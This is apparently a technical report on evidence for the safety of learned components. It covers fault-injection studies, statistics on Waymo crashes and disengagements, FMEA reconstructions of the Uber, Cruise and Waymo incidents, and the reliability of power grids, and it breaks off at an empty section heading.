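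A large network has too many numbers, bits and inputs to test every combination. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups values that respond similarly to a bit flip and injects more faults into the groups that are common and hard to predict. This reduced the number of injections by a factor of 45 on average for activations and 11 for weights. On a network small enough to test every activation fault for 5,000 inputs, TreeFI's estimates were closer to the true values than those of earlier sampling methods.

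Engineers can then compare the result with a hardware failure budget. ISO 26262 sets a limit of 10 failures per billion hours at its strictest level, ASIL D. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) gives a limit of 100 for the two levels below it. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) applies the strictest limit to a processor that runs neural networks.

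They divided the 10 failures among the parts of a larger chip by area. The smallest version of the processor had a share of 0.12, or 1.2 failures per billion hours. (The paper prints 0.12 failures, but its later figures fit 1.2.) At 0.3 milliseconds per run, the processor completes 12 million runs an hour, so it may produce a wrong output in at most 1 of every 10 million billion runs.

The researchers injected more than 2 million faults for each of three networks and combined the results with published rates of bit flips. All four versions of the processor missed the limit. Duplicating the most sensitive blocks and hardening others could bring them within it. These changes made the processor 38 percent larger, whereas duplicating everything would have doubled its size.

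The permitted rate is about a trillion times lower than the error rate of a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. Such a detector could still run on hardware that meets the limit, because fault injection compares the network's output with its fault-free output, not with what is on the road. A pedestrian the network misses both with and without the fault doesn't count as an error.

### Two flipped bits in a driving network

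*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving network in a simulated car, because a change in the network's output does not always change what the car does. The network is part of OpenPilot, an open-source system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. In each simulation, the car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and then met a curve, a slowing vehicle, a stopped vehicle or a car cutting in.

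The researchers flipped two bits in the network's weights, chosen either at random or by a search. For the search, they ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path, then looked among the top 100 for the bits whose flips pushed the path furthest in a dangerous direction. They also compared flips at random times with flips at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead.

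| Bits flipped | Timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched | Dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Flips found by the search caused a collision in about 85 percent of runs when timed for a dangerous moment, while random flips had almost no effect. On average, an unsafe state followed within four seconds of the flip. On a newer version of OpenPilot, flips found by the search caused forward collisions in 27.5 percent of runs.

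None of these percentages measures how often the system would fail on the road. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, and random faults would almost never hit the pairs that the search found. The random result is therefore the one to use in a hardware failure budget, although it is imprecise. Even 400 random runs without an accident would show only that fewer than about 0.75 percent of pairs cause one, so almost 400 million pairs could still be dangerous. The searched result is more useful for deciding which weights to protect and estimating what an attacker could do.

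The researchers chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory cannot repair them. However, such memory still detects two flips in the same stored word, and it repairs flips in separate words. The results therefore apply most directly to computers that lack this protection or keep running after the memory reports an error.

### Which faults to inject

These experiments can establish cause and effect because the researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. But the measured benefit applies only to the faults tested. Bires and colleagues flip one bit at a time and acknowledge that real faults may affect several bits or be correlated. Exposing the chip to radiation is more realistic, but expensive and hard to repeat. Zhao and colleagues leave out sensor errors, communication failures and software bugs.

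An FMEA can supply a list of faults to inject, so that each row of the worksheet leads to a test whose result replaces a guess in that row. The tests then leave out any faults that the worksheet omits. For example, a team that has not listed reflective clothing will not test for it.

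## Evidence from road vehicles in service

Cars on public roads meet conditions that nobody listed beforehand, so service records can reveal failures that both the worksheet and the tests missed. They also show how often the complete car crashes, but serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous mileage.

### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula for tests without a failure shows that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving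 day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost reached that distance. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It drove those miles while running a ride-hailing service, so the evidence came after release.

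Even this mileage is too low to show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet with none would fall just short of 95 percent confidence that its rate is below that average, and a fleet with one would need about 435 million miles to reach that confidence. The average also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor standard for cars that mostly drive in cities. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Measuring a death rate near the human average to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 50 years at the pace of the year to June 2026.

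Waymo has also reconstructed and simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but crashes caused by human drivers include no examples of mistakes that only a computer would make.

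### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Counting all of them would be unfair to Waymo, which must report any contact that allegedly causes damage. In 41 percent of its reported collisions, leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers often don't report such bumps. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and builds a human benchmark for them:

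1. It takes police records of crashes, and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo's own rate is per vehicle, so the benchmark must be too.
3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
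4. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary from one district to another.

Scanlon and colleagues (2024) and Kusano and colleagues (2024 and 2025) described this method in peer-reviewed papers. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. That peer review does not cover the latest numbers, but Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage that others need to repeat the calculation.

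These are the rates of crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, through June 2026:

| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

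Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The overall reduction of 82 percent therefore depends partly on where Waymo drives. Moving cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would increase the percentage even if the software stayed the same.

The human drivers covered billions of miles, so nearly all the chance variation comes from Waymo's smaller number of crashes. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79 to 85 percent. Waymo reports a 95 percent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, but this is based on about 3 crashes compared with an expected 58, so the interval is wider, from about 85 to 99 percent.

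Confidence intervals don't cover errors in the benchmark. The adjustment for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. But the human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference, and none of these problems seems nearly that large.

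Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed the point about old cars by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

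Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent comparison by IIHS. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but its crash rate in Austin was higher than theirs. The Austin result comes from a small sample, since Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles there even by June 2025, according to EVMagz.

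Crash types give more information about causes. Waymo publishes these counts of injury crashes, among others:

| Crash type | Expected from benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

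Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. The count includes Waymo cars that hit the vehicle ahead and Waymo cars hit from behind. An FMEA team would want to count these separately, since the first might indicate a missed object and the second unnecessary braking.

### A record that spans many versions

Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions. It argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each, and that researchers have long grouped similar safety features from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole. It is less informative about the version now on the road because, strictly speaking, the count should restart whenever the software changes.

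About 65 percent of the miles were driven in the year after June 2025, so the average mostly reflects recent versions. Even so, a bad release could easily go unnoticed in it. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, in which the fleet drove 8 million miles, it would cause about five extra crashes. That would raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, well within the margin of error.

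The service area changed too. Phoenix accounted for 48 percent of the total mileage up to June 2025 but 34 percent a year later, while Los Angeles's share grew from 17 to 25 percent. Weighting the human benchmark by location adjusts for this change, but it does not predict how Waymo's cars will perform in cities where they have never driven, or in snow, which is rare in its present cities. The published rates also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

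### Disengagements and recurrent-event models

Before driverless services existed, researchers mostly studied disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), by Hong, Min and colleagues, uses the disengagement reports that California requires from companies. It treats a car as a repairable system that can fail repeatedly, and estimates how the failure rate changed as the developers improved the system.

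Their model gives car i an expected number of events on day t of

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which is the same for every car of one company. If λ₀(t) falls over time, the company's cars need fewer takeovers for the same distance. The researchers compared three standard curves from software reliability with a flexible curve that can follow more irregular changes. They applied the model to two years of reports, from December 2017 to November 2019:

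| Company | Cars | Miles | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | About 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | About 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | Steady at about 0.6 |

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved overall, but some of the trends are less clear than they appear in the table. Pony AI's starting rate of 10 comes from two cars that drove very little in the first 200 days. Waymo's rate, calculated from the published parameters of the best standard curve, rises from about 0.08 to 0.09 over the first eight months and then falls to 0.06.

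They also found no sign that some of a company's cars were more prone to disengagement than others. Systematic failures in shared software would produce this result, but the result is only weak evidence of such failures because Waymo had fewer than two events per car on average and Cruise had about one for every two cars.

The same model works for crashes, though there are far fewer of them. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat a software change as a repair and warn that field records often vary more than the simple model allows. Events can cluster, such as when several cars meet the same unusual situation.

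A low disengagement rate can have several causes besides good software. The company may have moved its tests to easier roads, and the reports lack the data on speed and road type needed to correct for this. A bold test driver also takes over less often than a cautious one. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver doesn't notice, there is no disengagement to report.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that its disengagement reports are not for comparing companies. The reports also exclude commercial services, which now account for much of the driving. In April 2026 the department adopted rules that replace disengagements with other measures, including system failures, cars that get stuck and hard braking. Its earlier proposal defined hard braking by speed and force, so the count of such events would depend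 less on a test driver's judgement.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for a commercial permit. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury shows only that the injury-crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, a limit about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. The state therefore also requires a safety case.

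### Three failures as worksheet rows

Investigators' findings can show whether FMEA can accommodate the failures that actually happen. The rows below reconstruct three cases. The controls listed as missing are possible remedies, some of which the companies later adopted.

| Entry | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Waymo, freeways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Predict where people will go and brake in time | Respond safely after a collision | Stay out of closed ramps and lanes |
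| Failure mode | Unstable class, wrong predicted path | Drives on when it should stay still | Enters a construction zone at speed |
| Cause | Software did not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Errors about the pedestrian's location, the point of impact and the car's own position | Software missed the zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard |
| Effect | The car kills a pedestrian | The car drags an injured pedestrian | Higher risk of a collision |
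| Missing control | Emergency braking, or an alert to the operator | Stay still until someone has checked under the car | Advance information on closures; lower speed when in doubt |

#### Uber in Tempe

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg at night on a dry road with street lighting. The car had radar, lidar and a camera, but did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported.

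The car detected something about six seconds before the impact, according to KQED. At 39 miles per hour, its speed in the crash, it would have been more than 100 metres away. The software determined that the car had to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before impact. The car covered about 23 metres in that time, enough for prompt braking to make the collision much slower. But Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour, and the system did not alert the operator, Ratchet+Wrench (2018) reported. The operator braked less than a second after the impact.

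An analyst filling in a worksheet could easily have listed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, because people cross roads this way every day. It is less certain that the analyst would have listed the system's constant changes of classification. The guide word "intermittent" would have prompted the analyst to consider them, but Molloy and McDermid added it only later, so an analyst in 2017 might not have had it.

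The lack of emergency braking was deliberate, so Uber's engineers didn't need an FMEA to discover it. In an FMEA, they would probably have listed the operator as the control and given it a good detection score. That score would have been wrong, because an operator who gets no warning has to notice the danger unaided. The old military rule on undetected failures would have led an analyst to consider an inattentive operator.

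#### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet, according to Luu's account of the investigation, but she survived.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of it had hit her and made an error about its own position, so it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop (Carrier Management, 2024). Outsiders can't easily check this account because the published analysis is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024) also describes Exponent as known for working with defendants.

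A worksheet that covered only events up to the collision would have left out what happened afterwards. Moving out of traffic after a crash is a fallback, and it needs its own rows in the worksheet. STPA encourages analysts to ask when an action would be dangerous. An analyst who asked this about moving after a crash could have answered "when someone is under the car" without predicting any of the three errors.

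But listing the failure might not have led to action. Another vehicle throwing a person under a driverless car must have looked extremely unlikely, and the 2019 tables assign low priority even to a fatal failure if its occurrence rating is 1. The team would have done better to write a broader row covering any person near or under the car after any collision, because a control for that row would have worked no matter how the person got there.

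#### Waymo in construction zones

Car makers that recall vehicles must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 events. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

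Pan and colleagues warn about this kind of clustering. Thirteen events on three dates provide much less independent information than thirteen on separate dates, presumably because cars with the same software met similar closures on the same day.

Roadworks are common on freeways, so an FMEA worksheet written beforehand should have had a row for a missed closure. The other cause, that the software put too much weight on avoiding a different freeway hazard, would have been harder to foresee. Each function may have worked as intended, but the wrong one took precedence. An FMEA that examines one function at a time has no obvious row for that conflict.

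In response, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities, made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone, and arranged for more remote human assistance. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, Waymo recalled its cars again for entering closed freeway lanes, this time before it had a remedy ready. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three entries into construction zones in Burlingame, California, and a car that tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, but California barred its cars from the state's freeways.

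The second November recall is easier to connect to a guide word. A Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Applying "intermittent" to the detection of an officer leads directly to the question of what the car should do if the officer disappears for a moment. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that both recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

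#### Allowing for hindsight

All three failures fit into a worksheet, but this is a weak test of the method because it is easy to write a row for an accident that has already happened. Before the accident, that row would have been one of perhaps thousands, many describing accidents that never happened. A better test is whether the team would have given the row enough priority to act on it. For Uber, that depended on trust in the operator, and for Cruise, on an occurrence score that nobody could measure.

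A fairer test would give analysts only the design documents from before the failure, have them list and rank failure modes in a worksheet, and compare the worksheet with later recalls. Shebl and colleagues made a similar comparison with hospital incident reports. Ideally the analysts would not know about the accidents, but nearly all vehicle safety engineers have probably heard of the Tempe crash.

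### From a failure back to the worksheet

Engineers call the process of learning from failures in use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Pan and colleagues recommend combining it with FMEA for AI systems. For a driverless car, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. The company records each failure with the software version, the conditions and the number of similar situations the fleet has met.
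2. Engineers look for the worksheet row that covers it. If there is none, they add one and check for related failures that are also missing.
3. If there is a row, they correct whatever was wrong in it, which may be the cause, a score or a control.
4. They change the software, the operating limits or both, and test for side effects as well as for the original failure.
5. After the release, they measure the failure rate again and rescore the row.

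Waymo's filing on school buses illustrates much of this loop. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on.

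Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. They updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. On 2 December, Waymo decided to issue a recall. Its cars had received 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour but had caused no collisions.

The old feature was harmless until another part of the software changed, so a worksheet for the first version could have been correct and still have omitted this failure. Before each release, a team would have to review the rows for every function that uses the changed output, even if those functions have not changed.

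The last step of the loop is harder to verify. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked, after more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations happened after the update. The update may still have lowered the rate of violations, because the fleet drove far more miles in the year after it than in the two months before. If the cars met ten times as many school buses and had twice as many violations, the rate per bus would have fallen by 80 percent. But the later violations show that Waymo had not eliminated the effect, even if it had corrected the particular cause it found in 2025.

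The filings leave out much of what an FMEA team would need. In both the school-bus and the construction-zone reports, the cause field is blank, although Waymo explains the behaviour elsewhere in the form. Neither report gives the number of buses or construction zones that the cars passed correctly, so a reader can't calculate an occurrence score. Neither states whether Waymo had listed the failure beforehand.

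The process also depends on companies reporting fully. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 partly because, in the regulator's account, Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise repeated this allegation when it announced the results of its external reviews. An engineer who knew only about the first impact would have corrected the row for the collision and missed the one for the dragging.

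### From the fleet to a single component

A crash rate reflects everything that affects whether a crash happens, including the sensors, the planner, remote assistance and other drivers. Suppose one car's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and its other safeguards fail to prevent a crash in 1 of every 1,000 of those cases. A second car's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and its other safeguards fail in 1 of every 10,000 cases. Both cars hit 1 pedestrian in 10 million, although the second car's detector misses ten times as many.

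Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians can't provide an occurrence score for its detector. The detector may have found all seven people too late for the car to stop, or it may have missed thousands of others whom the car was never going to hit. The planner may also respond badly to a correct detection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars that detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a fast road and slow down but don't stop, a fault that retraining the detector would not have fixed.

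To measure the detector itself, a company would have to save its outputs with the raw sensor data, choose drives at random, and have people label what was there. It could not rely only on crashes, hard braking or disagreements between sensors, because none of these would occur if every sensor missed a pedestrian and the vehicle passed without incident.

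## Evidence for power grids

Thousands of Waymo's cars make similar trips every day, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. A grid operator runs only one grid, which engineers have designed so that most single failures do no visible harm. The effect of a learned component's error there depends on the grid's existing safeguards.

### How operators keep a grid reliable

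Reserves are power stations, batteries and large customers that an operator can call on within seconds or minutes. If a power station fails, the reserves have to replace its output before the frequency drops too far. Operators usually hold at least enough reserves to replace the largest single source on the grid. If the reserves run out, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers call this load shedding.

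Planners also have to make sure there are enough power stations. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, designs for one outage event in ten years, according to Farm and Dairy's *Pa. statewide energy regulator warns of power outages due to data centers*. The article describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator in which, in a severe scenario, growing demand and plant closures could cause about 13 shortages a year from 2030. On a grid that short of capacity, a forecasting error that reserves would absorb today could leave customers without power.

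The most important rule for transmission, called the N−1 rule, is that the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 500 megawatts (MW), share a flow of 1,200 MW. Each carries 400 MW, which is within its limit. If lightning disconnects one line, the other two have to carry 600 MW each, which exceeds their limits. The operator therefore has to keep the total at or below 1,000 MW, usually by having power stations at one end produce less and those at the other end produce more. An hour is insecure if the loss of any single element would cause an overload or push the voltage or frequency out of range.

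A protection relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker if they indicate a fault, often within a tenth of a second. It can fail to trip during a fault, in which case a backup relay disconnects a larger area slightly later. It can also trip a healthy line, which shifts that line's load onto other lines.

An FMEA analyst usually assumes that only one item fails at a time, and a grid that meets the N−1 rule can survive the loss of any single component. Both the analysis and the rule offer much less protection against common-cause failures.

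### A conventional worksheet for a transformer

FMECA works well for most grid equipment. For example, a large transformer can develop a short circuit in its windings or lose its cooling, or its tap changer (the switch that adjusts its voltage) can stick. A stuck tap changer lets the voltage drift, but the transformer still carries power. After a short circuit in the windings, a relay disconnects the transformer at once. Utilities can often find a developing fault by testing the transformer's oil for gases that form when the insulation overheats.

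To rank these modes, engineers can use the criticality formula λ × α × β × t. Suppose a transformer fails once in 100 years (λ = 0.01 per year) and half of its failures are short circuits in the windings (α = 0.5). A second transformer in the same substation can carry the whole load, so customers lose power only if the second is out of service at the time or fails before a replacement arrives. If the probability of that is 2 percent (β = 0.02), the probability that a given transformer causes such an outage in one year (t = 1) is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1, or 1 in 10,000. A utility with 500 such transformers should expect one such outage about every 20 years.

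These figures are invented, but a utility could replace them with real ones because many similar transformers have been ageing in similar ways for decades. The 2 percent figure is the least trustworthy because a single flood or fire could destroy both transformers.

### Worksheet rows for four learned functions

The rows below apply the same method to four tasks that a learned component could perform. "Lost load" means customers without power.

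| Entry | Demand forecasting | Security assessment | Protection | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Predict demand for the next day | Judge whether the grid would survive the loss of any one element | Disconnect faulty equipment and nothing else | Keep voltage and frequency in range |
| Failure mode | Prediction too low | Insecure hour classified as secure | Healthy line classified as faulty | Adjustment in the wrong direction |
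| Cause | Hotter weather than in the training data | Unfamiliar combination of lines in service | Few examples of faults near solar farms | Late or false measurement |
| Effect | Too little reserve, then lost load | The next fault overloads other lines | Wrong trip, then possible overload | Equipment trips to protect itself; possible lost load |
| Human safeguard | Staff can buy power or start another plant | Staff can run a full simulation | None in the time available | Staff can take over if they notice in time |
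| Physical or automatic safeguard | Reserves, load shedding | Relays on the overloaded lines | Spare capacity under the N−1 rule | Fixed limits, a conventional controller, relays |

People have the most time to react to errors in forecasting. Suppose the model predicts a peak of 40,000 MW, the operator arranges 1,500 MW of reserves on top of that, and demand reaches 42,000 MW. The operator is then 500 MW short and has to import power, pay customers to use less or disconnect some of them. But for hours before the peak, meters show demand rising faster than predicted, so staff can usually act before anyone loses power.

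A control error may leave only seconds to respond. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) notes that a forecasting model that drifts leads to a bad purchase, while a balancing model that drifts can take a bad control action in real time. Giving both failures the same detection score would ignore the difference in the time available to respond.

In the protection row, the N−1 rule usually covers a wrong trip, because the grid can survive the loss of one healthy line. But a learned relay would probably misjudge a current most often during a real fault nearby, when other relays have already disconnected the faulty line. The wrong trip would then be a second loss, which the rule doesn't guarantee the grid will survive.

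EEPower recommends keeping a complete record of what the AI system did and requiring human authority for every action that changes the state of the grid, either at the time or through a procedure approved in advance. Relays would need advance approval because nobody could approve their decisions within a tenth of a second. For a conventional relay, an engineer can read and check a setting such as "trip above 2,000 amperes". Approving a neural network in advance is a much weaker safeguard because the engineer can't know how it will respond to every possible current.

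An FMEA that examines automatic controllers one at a time could easily miss the main danger, which is how they interact. Xie warns in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* that several learning controllers can make a grid unstable even if each seems to work well alone. For example, one might raise the voltage while its neighbour lowers it, each reacting to the other's last change.

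Severity is also hard to score because it depends on the grid's condition at the time. A forecast that is 2,000 MW too low may only cost money on a mild April day but cause lost load in a heatwave. Separate rows for normal and stressed conditions would make sense here, as with the delivery vans.

### How often a missed insecure hour causes harm

Operators can check a grid's security by simulating the loss of each element in turn, but a large grid has thousands of elements, and some of the simulations are slow. A trained classifier can give an answer almost immediately. But if operators run the full simulation only when the classifier gives a warning, they do not examine the insecure hours that the classifier misses.

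Whether such a miss causes harm depends on whether a fault occurs in the same hour. With assumed figures, the calculation goes like this:

1. A year has 8,760 hours. If 2 percent of them are insecure, the grid is insecure for about 175 hours a year.
2. The classifier misses 1 percent of these, or about 1.75 hours a year.
3. In any hour, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would trigger the overload.
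4. The expected number of harmful coincidences is 1.75 × 0.001 = 0.00175 a year, or one in about 570 years.

The last step assumes that faults are no more likely in the missed hours than in others. On a very hot afternoon, air conditioners load the lines heavily, the lines sag towards the trees below, and fires and storms are more common. Few such afternoons will be in the training data, so the classifier may also be more likely to make a mistake. If faults are 20 times more likely in the missed hours, the hourly chance of a fault rises to 1 in 50, and the operator should expect a harmful coincidence about once in 29 years, even though the classifier's miss rate is still 1 percent.

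The factor of 20 would be very hard to measure from service records. In ten years, the classifier would miss about 18 insecure hours. Even if faults were 20 times more likely in those hours, there would be about a 70 percent chance that no fault occurred in any of them. A team would do better to run the classifier on many years of past conditions and compare the weather in the hours it missed with the weather when lines failed.

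Measuring the miss rate itself is easier. By the formula for tests without a failure, 299 independent insecure hours without a miss would support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. The grid in the example has 299 insecure hours in less than two years, but neighbouring hours are alike. If insecure hours come in episodes of ten, the operator may get only about 17 or 18 independent cases a year and need about 17 years to collect 299. Simulated cases can shorten the wait if they resemble the conditions the grid will meet.

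Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of this classifier. A program that labeled every hour "secure" would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss all 175 insecure hours a year, and with the original fault rate the operator should expect a harmful coincidence about every six years. A classifier that misses 1 percent of insecure hours and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of secure ones is right only 95 percent of the time, but it makes a harmful coincidence 100 times rarer. Its false alarms would still require the operator to run extra simulations or pay power stations to change their output in about 430 hours a year.

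After a harmful coincidence, relays would disconnect the overloaded line, and the other lines might carry its load without a blackout. The worst outcome is a cascade, in which each disconnected line overloads the next. This happened in August 2003, after a software fault stopped the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators did not realise that they were losing lines, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. The alarm software was conventional, but a classifier that wrongly reported a secure grid could leave operators just as unaware.

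### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

The N−1 rule assumes that separate power plants don't all fail together, but many solar plants in southern California did on 16 August 2016. The Blue Cut fire, burning near transmission lines in the Cajon Pass, caused a series of short circuits. Relays disconnected the faulty lines as intended. One fault lasted less than a twentieth of a second and didn't cut off any solar plants from the grid, but nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped.

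The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that a false frequency reading had caused about 700 MW of the loss. A solar plant's inverters turn direct current from the panels into alternating current, and their software estimates the grid's frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. The short circuit briefly distorted that wave. The software in many inverters calculated a frequency below 57 cycles per second and shut them down immediately, although the actual frequency stayed above 59.8. Much of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped supplying power because the voltage was low.

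The inverters contained no learned component, but the failure was systematic in the same way as a detector's errors. Inverters with the same software and settings received similarly distorted inputs and responded with the same error, so spreading generation over many plants gave the grid little protection.

An FMEA of a single solar plant could have listed "shuts down at normal frequency" and still rated its severity low, because the grid can easily survive the loss of one plant. The greater danger is that every inverter with the same software shuts down at once, but a plant's owner has little reason to include that failure in its FMEA. A grid operator would have to analyze it, and would need to know which plants share software. The same applies to a learned forecasting or control model that one vendor supplies to many utilities.

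The response also illustrates how FRACAS can work across companies. The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency added a delay so that a brief distortion no longer shuts them down. In October 2017, another wildfire, Canyon 2, caused similar faults, and about 900 MW of solar generation was lost, mostly because of how the inverters responded to abnormal voltage. None of the loss came from false frequency readings, so the delay had worked, but other causes of lost generation remained.

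### What simulations have measured

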